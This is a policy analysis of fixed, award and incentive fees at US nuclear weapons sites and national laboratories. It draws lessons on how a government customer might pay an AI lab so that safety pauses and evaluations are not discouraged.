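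DuPont earned nothing extra by continuing, and the government would have paid for any delay, so the restart is strong evidence against relying on a nominal fee alone to make a contractor pause. Later, on 17 August, after the department sent a stern letter, DuPont recommended shutting the reactor down for an estimated 48 days. The fee may have helped then, since a company on fixed-price milestones would have had a financial reason to resist.

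DuPont's approach to rules may explain why it prevented injuries so well but handled the restart so poorly. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1990) reports that DuPont expected reactor operators to follow procedures by rote, whereas commercial plants also expected theirs to use trained judgement. Rules work well for familiar hazards such as stairs and machinery, but the site's procedures gave no guidance on a mismatch like the one on 7 August. The department had also put off improvements in operator training, first proposed in 1981, because of "higher priority work". An AI lab would probably face many problems that its procedures did not anticipate.

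Even routine discipline had slipped by the end of DuPont's tenure. During tests on another Savannah River reactor in January 1989, technicians who could not find the right parts secured critical valves with nuts and bolts picked at random, then certified that they had used the proper ones. *Du Pont Blamed for Reactor Damage* (Peterson, 1989) describes this and more than two dozen operator errors in the week before an incident that damaged the reactor's cooling system.

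### Did DuPont conceal earlier incidents?

When Peach testified, members of Congress also released a DuPont memorandum from 1985 listing 30 serious reactor incidents at Savannah River. *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage and Fear* (Goodwin and Powell, 1988) describes two of them. In 1960 operators restarting a reactor let its power rise at more than 12 times the safe rate. In 1970 two fuel rods melted and contaminated the inside of a reactor. The public had known little about such incidents, and DuPont faced accusations of a cover-up.

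DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, called this "a bum rap" and said the company had told the government's regional offices about the incidents. Remick said the plant had run a formal reporting system since 1967 and had sent the government incident reports twice a year. He also said DuPont had compiled the list of 30 because an advisory committee had asked it to learn from past mistakes. Remick was vice-chairman of that committee, so he was partly defending his own work. But Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s, did not recall hearing about many of the incidents, and department officials admitted that they and their predecessors had withheld reports of serious accidents from the public.

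Both accounts could be true if DuPont reported the incidents locally and local officials did not pass them on. Robert Seamans, who had led one of the agencies that preceded the department, suspected that officials had not wanted to alarm the public, attract blame to the operators or raise doubts about the supply of plutonium and tritium. The department's managers also sometimes held back criticism from their own staff. The Christian Science Monitor's *DOE and its own nuclear waste* describes how they declined to finalize an engineer's critical report on waste storage at Savannah River, which kept it from routine release. None of these motives depended on DuPont's fee, so a different fee might not have revealed the incidents any sooner.

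### How much did the fee matter?

Westinghouse took over Savannah River in April 1989. Unlike DuPont, it earned a base fee plus an award fee that depended partly on safety, but old attitudes persisted. That September, Westinghouse found that someone had disabled a safety alarm on the P-reactor because it was annoying. About five other people had known. Some managers called breaches of procedure "defensible" or "insignificant". GAO also described complacency among the department's own staff and at plants run by other contractors, so DuPont's nominal fee cannot fully explain the complacency at Savannah River.

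The change of contractor is still a poor test of how the two fees affected safety. Nearly all of DuPont's 6,500 employees were due to keep their jobs, and GAO's examples come from the first year. At the same time, the government tightened its supervision, Congress created an independent safety board, and Westinghouse brought in managers from commercial nuclear plants. The reactors were also idle, and according to Physics Today they were still closed in 1991. If safety had improved quickly, any of these changes could have caused it.

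Production pressure makes DuPont's record hard to interpret. Energy Secretary John Herrington admitted in 1988 that the department had often neglected safety to keep weapons production on schedule. Hanford's builders had worked under even greater pressure during World War II. A contractor on a nominal fee might behave more cautiously for a customer that was willing to wait.

Secrecy also weakened one of the main motives that replaced profit, DuPont's concern for its reputation, because an accident that the public never hears about does little damage to a reputation. Patriotism could encourage care, but it could equally encourage a company to keep producing material that the President had called vital to national security. The most reliable motive was probably DuPont's own safety tradition, which the government had not created and could not easily have demanded from another company. Sandia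 adds little evidence, because it mainly engineered and tested weapons, and its hazards differed from those of a large production reactor.

### Why both companies left

DuPont announced in October 1987 that it would not renew its contract. The Los Angeles Times' *Wants $75 Million in Severance for 6,500 Who Aren't Losing Jobs* reports that DuPont was leaving because its expertise was no longer unique, the government seemed to be retreating from full protection against liability, and the work had become increasingly controversial. DuPont had taken the job partly to protect its reputation, which the work was now damaging. Days after the announcement, the National Academy of Sciences criticised the plant's condition, which it blamed chiefly on the department's lax supervision.

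DuPont's departure also showed that a contractor working for a nominal fee can still be expensive. DuPont asked the government for $75 million in severance pay for its employees, although almost all of them were about to do the same jobs for Westinghouse. It argued that the 1950 contract required the government to cover all its costs. The department refused, and Herrington suggested that DuPont pay the money itself in return for being freed from the risks of running the plant.

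AT&T announced in May 1992 that it wanted to leave Sandia. The cold war was over, and the company wanted to concentrate on telecommunications. Its replacement, the defence company Martin Marietta, was to receive $10.3 million in fees for the first year. The government had to pay a fee at both sites once the original reasons for working without profit had faded.

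## How are nonprofit laboratories paid, and does it matter for safety?

DuPont and AT&T were commercial companies that gave up a profit. By contrast, the US government often pays a fee to the nonprofits, such as universities, that run its laboratories, even though they have no shareholders to pay. At Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, the fee has changed greatly from one operator to the next. These changes offer a rough test of whether the fee, or the operator's nonprofit status, affects safety.

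Los Alamos is a federally funded research and development center, an organisation that does long-term research for a government sponsor. The sponsor trusts the operator more than it would an ordinary contractor. The standard agreement in the Department of Energy's *Federally funded research and development center sponsoring agreement* (2024), for example, provides for access to government data beyond what a normal contract allows. These centers received $15.4 billion in fiscal 2020, about a tenth of federal research and development spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The operator can be a university, another nonprofit or a company. The Department of Energy hires operators for its centers through management and operating contracts.

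### Why a nonprofit receives a fee

Cost reimbursement does not cover every cost. The August 2026 terms in the *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* for Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, generally exclude the operator's head-office expenses and also exclude pay for board members who work for its parent organisations. A nonprofit that received no fee would have to cover these costs from other sources. The Department of Energy (2024) confirmed that its operators, whatever their legal form, must follow cost rules written for commercial organisations. Stanford University's accelerator laboratory, SLAC, had objected that this could reduce the number of organisations willing to do the work.

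Officials still have to decide whether the uncovered costs justify a fee. Under *Fee requirements for FFRDCs*, which applies to the Defense Department's nonprofit centers, they consider a center's retained earnings, planned purchases of buildings or equipment, unreimbursed costs, and working capital, which is the cash it needs to pay bills before the government repays it.

The Department of Energy (1999) set out similar considerations in a rule it has since rewritten, and added the operator's exposure to liability, the usefulness of a fee as an incentive and the need to attract good operators. A schedule set the maximum fee as a percentage of estimated cost, and the percentage fell as the budget grew. Production contractors could receive the maximum, but a senior procurement official had to approve any laboratory fee above 75 percent of it. Officials also had to consider any tax advantages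 the operator had.

The department had first proposed tighter limits on fees for nonprofits, and most of the organisations that commented opposed them. Some disputed the department's assumption that financial incentives would motivate laboratory operators, and asked it to emphasise other rewards. The department dropped the special limits but kept the link between fee and performance. It had recently made operators liable for more of their own mistakes, including costs caused by imprudent management, and accepted that the fee should compensate them for this risk. Part of a nonprofit's fee is therefore available to cover such costs, and the operator keeps that money in years when there are none.

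The resulting fees are small compared with a laboratory's budget but large in absolute terms. For fiscal 2026, the Department of Energy's *Modification No. P00230* (2025) gives the operator of Los Alamos a fixed fee of $22.8 million and an award fee of up to $29.1 million. Together they equal about 2.3 percent of the estimated cost of $2.28 billion. Tri-Valley CAREs' *What NNSA’s FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us* reports that the operator of Lawrence Livermore, the country's other main nuclear weapons design laboratory, earned about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million in fiscal 2025.

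### Three operators at Los Alamos

The University of California ran Los Alamos from the laboratory's founding in 1943. In 2003 Congress required the government to open the contract to competition (Eklund and Oakley, 2007, *An Introductory Guide to UC's Ties to LANS LLC and LLNS LLC*). Los Alamos National Security won the contract and took over in 2006. It was a for-profit company that included the university and the engineering firm Bechtel. In 2018 the government replaced it with Triad, which Bryan (2018) describes as a team of the University of California, Texas A&M University and Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation.

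The annual fee rose from less than $10 million under the university to about $60 million under the company, according to the National Academies' *Selected Supporting Information*. About $22 million of the new fee was fixed, and the company could earn up to $52 million more as an award fee. The fee stayed well above the university's after the return to a nonprofit team. In its draft terms for the 2018 contract, the government offered up to $30 million a year, but it raised the limit to $50 million after industry objected, the trade publication Exchange Monitor reported. Triad earned $33.1 million in its first year and $47.5 million in fiscal 2025, about five times what the university had earned on its own.

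| Operator | Annual fee | Share of available fee that depended on performance | Examples of safety problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, to 2006 | Under $10 million | Not comparable | Laser injury and near-total halt to work in 2004 |
| Los Alamos National Security, 2006–2018 | About $60 million | About 70 percent | Halt to plutonium work in 2013; burst waste drum in 2014 |
| Triad, since 2018 | $33 million to $48 million | 56 percent | Electric shocks and contamination in 2025 |

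The safety record was poor in some respects under all three operators. In July 2004, after a laser injured a student's eye and classified computer disks appeared to be missing, the university's laboratory director, Pete Nanos, stopped almost all work at Los Alamos. Some of it did not resume for months. Investigators later concluded that the missing disks had never existed.

In 2013, when the for-profit company ran Los Alamos, another director halted most work in the main plutonium building because of weaknesses in the laboratory's precautions against accidental chain reactions. The next year, a drum of waste that the laboratory had packed incorrectly burst in an underground repository, and the government sharply cut the company's fee.

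The two operators halted work under very different fee arrangements. The university stood to earn little whatever it did, while most of the company's fee depended on the customer's opinion of its work. The government was reimbursing both operators' costs, which fits the argument that reimbursement makes a pause affordable. The company's halt also suggests that a large award fee does not necessarily prevent a halt. But both directors acted after known safety lapses, and an AI lab might have to stop on weaker evidence, before anything had gone wrong.

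The latest assessment of Triad shows how little of a large fee may depend on safety. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that manages nuclear weapons work, divided the 2025 award fee among six goals. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) describes a high number of safety incidents across the site, including electric shocks after failures to isolate equipment from its power supply, and breached gloves in the sealed boxes where staff handle plutonium. Some faults in fire protection systems had long gone unrepaired.

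Most of these problems fell under a goal worth $4.27 million, which also covered security, finance, legal work and computing. NNSA rated Triad "very good" on that goal and paid 85 percent of the money, so Triad lost about $640,000, just over 1 percent of the total fee it earned that year. NNSA also credited Triad with real safety improvements, including the correction of 534 electrical problems after one incident, so the high rating doesn't mean NNSA ignored safety. It praised a new process for handling possible chain-reaction hazards partly because it reduced unnecessary work stoppages. Reducing such stoppages may be good management, but an AI lab that wanted a high rating could conclude from similar praise that its customer disliked pauses.

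### What else changed at Los Alamos

These episodes cannot show which fee was safest, because they differ in kind and a serious accident may reflect an earlier operator's decisions. The University of California was also part of all three operators, so the contrast between nonprofit and for-profit management is weaker than the names suggest.

When the company took over in 2006, Los Alamos also had less money for its work. The laboratory had to pay about $65 million more a year in state and local taxes, from which the university had been exempt, and about $30 million in new pension contributions. Including the higher fee, the National Academies estimated that the change added roughly $140 million a year to the laboratory's costs. The change saved the government money elsewhere, but those savings did not go to the laboratory. If safety had declined, the tighter budget could have been the cause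 as easily as the profit motive.

The work has since become more demanding. In fiscal 2025 Triad completed its first stockpile-quality plutonium core for a new warhead and moved the plutonium building towards operating around the clock. More hours of hazardous work give people more chances to get hurt, even if the operator is as careful as before.

*Returning Los Alamos to Non-Profit Mindset Key to Big Triad Win* (Leone, 2018) nevertheless reports a University of California executive's view that removing the profit-seeking mindset had been key to keeping the university on the management team. The executive had an obvious interest in saying so, and the award fee still gives Triad financial targets to meet.

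### Proposals to return to fixed fees

By 2014 Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz wanted to lower the larger fees and move towards what officials called a "public interest" model. Bruce Held, who had recently led NNSA, suggested that the high fees at Los Alamos and Livermore did not motivate performance.

A contract extension at Sandia that May moved in this direction, although its operator, Lockheed Martin, was a company. Jacobson (2014), in *In Sandia Extension, NNSA Ups Available Fixed Fee*, reports that the fixed fee rose by $6.7 million, to $25 million a year, while the fee at risk fell from $9.8 million to $2.8 million. The total available stayed at about $28 million, but the share at risk fell from about 35 percent to 10 percent. One industry official asked, "How can you bring the hammer down now?" Another thought Lockheed had wanted a higher fee and settled for a more certain one.

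In November 2014 a panel created by Congress and led by Norman Augustine and Admiral Richard Mies concluded that the governance of the nuclear weapons complex was inefficient and ineffective, according to the National Academies' *Report 1 on Tracking and Assessing Governance and Management Reform* (2017). The panel favoured replacing award fees with fixed fees. The DOE Lab Commission (2015), which reviewed the department's national laboratories, also urged the department to replace award fees with a fixed fee at competitive rates. It wanted the department to give laboratories more freedom in return for transparency and good performance, and to supervise more closely those that had not earned its trust.

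In 2022, after about 250 interviews with current and former leaders, an internal NNSA panel repeated the argument that award fees could set national security against a company's bottom line (Leone, 2022, *NNSA report calls for reform of management and ops contracts*). Senior managers and corporate boards wanted to score well on each year's milestones, which were not always what the country most needed. The panel proposed five-year contracts that could be extended by another five years for good performance. It acknowledged that award fees had attracted more bidders.

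These proposals address the danger that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because they weaken the reward for what the customer can measure. But the evidence for them is mostly the judgement of experienced insiders, and none of it shows that laboratories on fixed fees had fewer accidents. The "hammer" objection is also weaker if officials seldom withhold much of the fee. In fiscal 2025, every weapons laboratory and plant with a published percentage received between 89 and 92 percent of its available fee, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. The operators included nonprofits and companies. An award fee that varies so little is almost a fixed fee, except that managers still have to spend time pursuing the score.

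The department has not adopted the proposals at its weapons laboratories. Its December 2025 amendment for Los Alamos keeps a fixed fee of 1 percent of estimated cost and an award fee of up to 1.275 percent in every remaining option year. NNSA's *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* keeps an award fee at Livermore. Los Alamos has moved partly toward the proposals, since about 56 percent of its available fee is now at risk, down from about 70 percent under the for-profit company.

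### Fines and liability

The size of the fee also limits how much a nonprofit can be fined. The Atomic Energy Act allows the Department of Energy to fine contractors that break its nuclear safety rules. The act used to exempt several laboratory operators by name, including the University of California. In 2005 Congress ended the exemption for new contracts, but it capped total fines for nonprofits, though not for companies, at the fees they receive under the contract in one year.

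Fermilab's contract similarly limits some other liabilities, including certain costs of imprudent management, to 1.25 times the operator's maximum performance fee in any year. Without such limits, a university might refuse the work, because a single accident could use up money meant for teaching. But the limits also mean that a smaller fee brings a lower maximum penalty. If a nonprofit AI lab worked for a fee of one dollar under the same rule as the nuclear laboratories, the government could fine it no more than one dollar. A customer that wanted fines to matter would need to pay a larger fee or set the cap in some other way.

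### Nonprofit and public-benefit AI developers

Some frontier labs have legal structures meant to restrain the profit motive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Neither company would count as a nonprofit under Fermilab's contract, which treats a joint organisation as a nonprofit only if every member is one. A government using this definition would treat both labs as commercial contractors.

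A developer could instead create a separate nonprofit to run the public project, perhaps with a university, much as Triad's members did. Fermilab's operator must be a separate entity that exists only to run the laboratory, and the operator's parent organisations must guarantee its performance. The same separation would suit an AI project, though the parent company would still benefit from faster work if it could use the results in its own products.

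A true nonprofit cannot distribute a surplus to shareholders, but it can spend one on researchers, salaries and computing. An AI nonprofit that could spend its fee on training its own models would have a strong reason to earn as much as possible. The 1999 rule required laboratory operators to identify their retained earnings and plan how to use them. An AI customer could go further and restrict any surplus to purposes such as safety research, so that a larger fee would not help the lab build its next model.

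## Do award fees reward safe performance?

The safety problems at Los Alamos in 2025 cost Triad just over 1 percent of its fee. With an award fee, officials set the amount after seeing what happened, so they could penalize such problems much more heavily or reward a contractor for stopping work. Whether they encourage caution in this way depends on how they score performance and what else they want from the contractor.

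### From plan to payment

NASA's award-fee rules, revised in December 2025, follow the cycle of plan, board review and official decision (NASA, 2025). The plan usually weights each factor and divides the available fee among evaluation periods of roughly six to twelve months. Officials can change the factors before a new period if they give the contractor 30 days' notice.

When a period ends, the officials who monitored the work report to an evaluation board. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) describes the Defense Department's version, in which the contractor may also submit a self-assessment and brief the board. The official who sets the fee usually comes from outside the programme. The contractor can appeal against the initial decision, but only to the same official. NASA's official must announce a rating within 45 days of the end of the period, and NASA pays within 60.

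On major weapons programmes, members of the award-fee board generally come from the office that runs the programme, according to *Defense Acquisitions*, testimony by GAO's head (Walker, 2006). They know the work best, but they also have some interest in reporting that it is going well.

NASA multiplies the score for each factor by its weight and adds up the results. Cost control must carry at least 25 percent of the weight, and subcontracting with small businesses and similar firms carries another 10 percent. That leaves at most 65 percent for schedule and the technical factor, which includes safety.

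Suppose a customer used these rules for an AI lab that could earn a fee of up to $30 million over six months, with weights of 50 percent for technical work and 15 percent for schedule. The lab scores 80 for technical work and subcontracting, and 90 for cost and schedule. Its weighted total is 84, so it earns 84 percent of the fee, or $25.2 million. If safety makes up a fifth of the technical score, careless work that cuts the safety score from 80 to 30 lowers the total by 5 points and costs the lab $1.5 million. A long pause that cuts the schedule score from 90 to 40 lowers the total by 7.5 points and costs the lab $2.25 million. With these invented figures, the lab loses more by pausing than by neglecting safety, and its overall rating would be "very good" in both cases.

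An official could correct for this by forgiving the delay. NASA's rules also let the official award nothing for a whole period after a major safety breach, such as a fatal accident. But a lab that neglected safety without having a major breach would lose only the 5 points.

Some work takes much longer than six months to judge. On a contract for a finished product, such as a spacecraft, NASA treats each interim rating as provisional and pays at most 80 percent of that period's fee. It judges the whole job again at the end, and the contractor may have to pay money back. This would suit an AI system whose dangers emerged late in development, but it wouldn't help with dangers that emerged after the contract closed.

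### Forty years with little evidence

The Navy issued one of the first award-fee contracts in 1962, for support work on Kwajalein, in the Pacific. Soon afterwards, the Atomic Energy Commission tried award fees in research, on the NERVA project to build a nuclear-powered rocket. It could not set numerical goals in advance, so it based the fee for Aerojet-General and its subcontractor Westinghouse on performance reports and its own overall evaluation. Ramey wrote in 1964 that the trial had produced no reportable results yet and did not appear to have "wrought any miracles".

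By 2005 the Defense Department still had little evidence that award fees worked. From a sample of 93 contracts, drawn from 597 with award or incentive fees that were active between 1999 and 2003, GAO estimated that the department had paid about $8 billion in award fees regardless of how the projects turned out. The median contractor had received 90 percent of the available fee. Contractors earned 70 percent or less in only 9 percent of evaluation periods, and nothing in 1 percent.

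The Army's Comanche helicopter ran 33 months behind schedule and $3.7 billion, or 41 percent, over its development budget before the government cancelled it in 2004. Its main contractor had received 85 percent of the available award fee, or $202.5 million. The development cost of SBIRS High, a system of infrared satellites, roughly doubled, and its first two satellites were more than a year late. Its contractor received 74 percent of the available award fee, or $160.4 million.

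Officials paid these sums partly because they were grading something other than results. On one Navy shipbuilding contract, half of the award fee, or $28 million, depended on management criteria such as how responsive the contractor was and whether it submitted accurate proposals and timely data. Award fees were supposed to encourage excellence, but Walker told Congress that about half of the sampled contracts allowed 70 percent or more of the fee for performance that the plan called acceptable, average or satisfactory.

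On about half of the contracts, officials moved unearned fee into a later period, giving contractors a second chance to earn it. GAO estimated that this practice, called rollover, made $669 million available to contractors again. The Joint Strike Fighter programme rolled over every unearned dollar, so its contractors could still earn the maximum despite cost and technical problems.

Earlier research cited by GAO suggests that habit contributed to the high scores. Many officials assumed that the contractor should get the full fee unless they could point to a specific failure. This assumption makes it especially easy to earn the full fee for safety, because a contractor can take a serious risk for years without such a failure. Lack of training doesn't seem to explain the high scores, because most board members had received some.

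Officials did withhold money when a fee plan gave them little discretion. The contractor for the Airborne Laser, an aircraft-mounted missile defence weapon, had received 95 percent of its available fee despite rising costs and delays. In 2002 the department tied the fee to a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed the date and earned none of the $73.6 million on offer. However, an all-or-nothing deadline like this would give an AI lab a strong reason to proceed with a system before it was safe.

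GAO showed that fees did not follow results, but it did not show that fees had no effect. Weapons projects also fail because of unrealistic plans and immature technology, which are often the customer's fault. Officials believed that award or incentive fees had improved performance on 77 percent of the contracts, and they cited more attentive managers on award-fee contracts. The department had never checked whether contracts with these fees turned out better than contracts without them.

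### Reforms after 2007

The large sums spent on award-fee contracts forced the government to change its rules. Federal agencies spent more than $300 billion on these contracts from fiscal 2004 through 2008, according to Nextgov's *New rule targets award fees* (2009). In December 2007 the White House budget office issued guidance on using the fees properly, and Congress also passed legislation on their use. In October 2009, DoD, GSA and NASA's *FAR Case 2008-008, Award Fee Language Revision* (2009) set a government-wide rule. It introduced the rating scale that appears in Hanford's plan, which caps the fee for satisfactory work at half the available amount. It also banned rollover and required agencies to collect data on whether the fees worked. Sixteen months later, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; Award-Fee Contracts* (2011) ended provisional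 payments, which contractors had received before officials rated their work.

The early reforms saved money where officials followed them. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2009) estimated that the Defense Department would save more than $450 million on 50 contracts between April 2006 and October 2010 by no longer routinely giving contractors a second chance to earn fees they had missed. Other agencies were slower to change. The scoring system at the Department of Energy's Office of Science, for example, allowed a contractor to receive up to 84 percent of its fee even if its work did not meet expectations. Only the Defense Department collected data on award fees, and the five agencies in the study generally had no effective way to tell whether the fees improved performance.

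In 2013 NASA's inspector general called the agency's practice of judging finished products twice a form of rollover, because a contractor could win back at the end the fee it had lost along the way, The Washington Times (2013) reported. NASA denied overpaying anyone, and its 2025 rules keep the practice. In an AI project, a final review would let the customer take back fee if a hidden danger came to light, but it could also let the contractor recover fee it had lost through real carelessness. The customer could avoid this by letting the review lower earlier ratings but never raise them. NASA does something similar after a major safety breach, when it removes that period's fee from the final total.

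Large overruns have continued under award fees. NASA hired Bechtel in 2019 to build a launch tower for its Moon programme for $383 million, with delivery due in March 2023. By February 2026, when NASA ordered Bechtel to stop, the contract had grown to almost $1.6 billion, according to NASA Watch's *NASA OIG Does Cleanup On All The Artemis Changes*. The prospect of a lower fee did not keep the project on budget, though the growth alone doesn't show that officials overpaid Bechtel.

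### Safety scores at Rocky Flats

Officials who set award fees can at least see cost and delay, but they may award high fees even when inspectors find safety problems. GAO found that Rockwell International, which ran the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, received $26.8 million in award fees for fiscal 1986 through 1988, about 84 percent of the amount available. The plant made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. During those years, the Department of Energy's own inspectors carried out three safety appraisals there and made 230 recommendations. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988) says these generally concerned weak radiation and fire protection and managers who gave too little attention to safety.

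The people who set the fee knew about many of these problems but played them down and gave more weight to production, according to GAO's *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats Do Not Adequately Reflect Environmental, Safety, and Health Problems* (1989). DOE headquarters did not review their decisions.

Averaging safety with other categories hid much of the decline in Rockwell's safety performance at Rocky Flats. GAO's *Information on Award Fees Paid at Selected DOE Facilities* (1989), which compared Rocky Flats with five other sites, shows that Rockwell's safety and health score fell from 87 in the second half of fiscal 1987 to 80 in the next six months, while its overall score fell only from 92.1 to 90.8. Half a year later, its safety score was 81 and its overall rating was "excellent" again.

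| Facility | Weight on environment, safety and health, 1987 | Same, 1988 | Share of available fee paid, 1987 | Same, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed Materials Production Center, Ohio | 50% | 35% | 46.5% | 63.7% |
| Rocky Flats, Colorado | 25–30% | 20–30% | 81.5% | 79.7% |
| Y-12, Tennessee | 25% | 25% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| West Valley, New York | 10–15% | 15–20% | 70.7% | 77.0% |
| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, New Mexico | 0–15% | 10–15% | 70.9% | 84.6% |
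| Pantex, Texas | 0–10% | 10% | 80.0% | 89.0% |

Contractors earned the smallest share of the fee at the site with the heaviest weight on safety, and the largest share at the site with the lightest weight in 1988. A heavier weight may have made officials stricter. But the site with the heaviest weight, the Ohio plant, also had the worst environmental score of the six, a "marginal" 70 in early 1987, so its contractor would probably have earned less under any weighting. At Y-12, the safety rating dropped from "excellent" to "satisfactory" between the two years, and the share of the fee paid fell by less than two percentage points. These labels meant little, since Y-12's evaluators in early 1988 called a score of 86 for environmental work "excellent" and a score of 85 for safety "satisfactory".

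The weapons sites have since received higher and more uniform shares of their available fees. Rocky Flats, Y-12 and Pantex received 77 to 89 percent in 1987 and 1988, while sites across the weapons complex received 89 to 92 percent in fiscal 2025. Better performance may explain some of the rise.

### A satisfactory score that became good

The government acted because the Rockwell fees embarrassed it. *50 USC 2782* bars the energy secretary from paying an award fee at a defence nuclear site without considering whether the contractor has obeyed safety and environmental law. The department began to require that environment, safety and health make up at least 51 percent of each evaluation, and that headquarters approve each fee.

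Rockwell's successor, EG&G, worked for a fixed fee until March 1991, and its first award-fee period under the new system ran from April to June. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992) reports that the evaluation board listed 29 significant deficiencies and scored EG&G at 76, or "satisfactory", which earned no award fee. The manager of the department's Rocky Flats office, who had the final say, raised the score to 86, or "good", even though a "good" rating under the plan meant that there were no significant deficiencies. EG&G received $1,733,300.

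The manager credited EG&G with creating a safety culture, although the board had found its efforts insufficient. He also cited on-time deliveries of non-nuclear products and better press coverage. He did not change the scores for individual areas, so GAO could not tell whether safety accounted for the required 51 percent of the result. He answered that everything EG&G did at the plant related directly or indirectly to safety.

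He had a reasonable argument for some leniency. EG&G had inherited a plant in terrible condition, the plan judged it against standards that he thought no contractor could yet meet, and a fee that is out of reach gives a contractor no incentive. But if the department wanted to reward progress, it could have said so in the plan and defined what counted as progress. Instead, EG&G learned that a poor report from the board need not reduce its fee much. The department's weapons office supported the higher score, while its safety office objected but had only an advisory role. This was a single decision covering three months, but the department made it under rules it had just rewritten to prevent this kind of outcome.

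### When judgement could reward caution

A NASA paper, *The advantages of cost plus award fee contracts*, argues that these contracts are the best choice for the one-of-a-kind development projects that make up most of the agency's work, even though the contracts take more effort from both sides. The main reason, given in the 2009 rule, is that officials can consider the conditions under which a contractor worked as well as what it achieved. For example, NASA officials must take account of bad weather that delays a launch when they judge how well a contractor controlled costs. A customer could treat a justified pause in AI training in the same way, or reward it. A formula could do this only if the people who wrote it had foreseen the reason for the pause.

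Formulas can also produce fees far larger than the work justifies. Layton (1997), the Department of Energy's inspector general, told Congress that the department once paid a $225,000 incentive fee for replacing a ventilation fan, work that cost $25,000 that year. An evaluator with any discretion would probably have noticed the mismatch.

To judge safety well, evaluators would need evidence that was not chosen by the contractor. In an AI project, they would need access to the models and to all test results, including the bad ones, and staff able to interpret them. The official at Savannah River could not check DuPont's explanation for the failed reactor restart, and would have been no better able to score it.

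The people who rate the contractor would also need some independence from the people waiting for the product. The manager at Rocky Flats was rating EG&G while his department was trying to restart production there, and his justification mentioned both the restart and deliveries. A customer could set aside part of the fee for safety alone and let a separate safety office decide how much of it to award, so that early delivery could not make up for weak testing.

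The award-fee plan would have to state in advance how officials will judge a lab's decision to pause work over a suspected danger. Otherwise, if the suspicion turned out to be wrong, the pause would look like waste when they scored it. They should judge the pause by what the lab knew when it stopped, and a justified pause should not lower the lab's scores for cost or schedule.

Finally, officials would have to be willing to give low scores. In GAO's 2005 study, the median payment for a single evaluation period was 93 percent of the fee available. At that rate, the AI lab in the earlier example could gain at most another $2.1 million of its $30 million fee by being more careful, and it could easily lose more than that by finishing late.

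## How do formula fees trade off cost, schedule and performance?

An award fee can penalise carelessness only if officials are willing to give low scores. An incentive fee leaves them much less choice because a formula sets the amount. The contractor can also use the formula to work out in advance how much each extra test or month of delay will cost it.

### The formula and its limits

Written out, the formula for a cost incentive is:

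fee = target fee + contractor's share × (target cost − actual cost)

Suppose the target cost is $1,000 million, the target fee is $80 million and the share ratio is 70/30 (customer/contractor). The contract sets a minimum fee of $30 million and a maximum of $140 million. If the work costs $1,100 million, the fee is 80 + 0.3 × (1,000 − 1,100), or $50 million.

| Actual cost ($ million) | Fee by the formula alone | Fee the lab receives | Customer's total payment |
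|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 155 | 140 | 890 |
| 800 | 140 | 140 | 940 |
| 900 | 110 | 110 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 80 | 1,080 |
| 1,100 | 50 | 50 | 1,150 |
| 1,167 | 30 | 30 | 1,197 |
| 1,300 | −10 | 30 | 1,330 |

The incentive stops at a cost of about $1,167 million, an overrun of just under 17 percent. Above that, the customer keeps reimbursing costs and the fee stays at $30 million, so the lab is in effect working for a fixed fee. The incentive also stops below $800 million, where the lab earns no extra fee for further savings. The cost of training a new kind of AI system is hard to predict, so a project could easily end up outside this range.

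### What a safety evaluation costs the lab

Now suppose the customer also deducts $5 million from the fee for each month the lab is late. The lab is on target and on schedule when it considers an extra safety evaluation that would cost $20 million and take three months. The evaluation would reduce the lab's fee by $6 million through the cost share and $15 million through the delay, or $21 million in all. A three-month pause would trigger the same $15 million deduction.

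The contract also deducts $30 million for skipping a necessary evaluation, but the customer has only a 20 percent chance of finding out, so the expected penalty is $6 million. A lab that cared only about its fee would skip the evaluation and be $15 million better off on average.

The schedule deduction causes all of that difference. Without it, the evaluation would cost the lab $6 million, the same as the expected penalty, and even a little professional pride would be enough to make the lab test. Because of the deduction, the customer would have to raise the chance of detection to 70 percent or the penalty to $105 million, which is more than the lab's entire target fee. If the $30 million minimum also limits safety deductions, the lab can lose at most $50 million, and the customer would have to catch at least 42 percent of skipped evaluations.

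If the target cost included the evaluation, the lab could skip it and collect $6 million for the saving. Reimbursing evaluations separately, outside the formula, would help more. The Department of Defense's *Guidance on Using Incentive and Other Contract Types* (2016) notes that one contract can combine items with different payment terms. The customer could also set the delivery date three months later, which would remove the $15 million deduction. But if the contract also rewarded speed, as the Department of Energy's did at Rocky Flats, the lab would still gain by skipping the evaluation.

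Ramey warned of the same danger at the Atomic Energy Commission's plants, where contractors might skimp on maintenance. He thought government ownership made the problem worse, presumably because a contractor could raise its fee by letting the government's equipment wear out. The commission tried the formula anyway at a Florida plant run by General Electric. Officials there were enthusiastic, but Ramey thought it was too early to judge the results. In an AI project, the equivalent of maintenance might be security, monitoring and record-keeping, which a lab could neglect for months without visibly affecting the model.

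Ramey also doubted that the formula suited much of the commission's work. The formula depends on an accurate target, but a customer that can estimate the cost accurately could usually agree on a fixed price instead. He supposed that some projects' costs could be estimated well enough to set a target but not a fixed price, and said the commission had found few such projects.

### When the contractor pays every extra dollar

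A fixed-price incentive contract shares costs in the same way, but it limits what the customer pays instead of guaranteeing the contractor a minimum fee. Once the total reaches a ceiling price, the contractor pays all further costs itself. Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, explains how to find the cost at which this happens, known as the point of total assumption:

point of total assumption = target cost + (ceiling price − target price) ÷ customer's share

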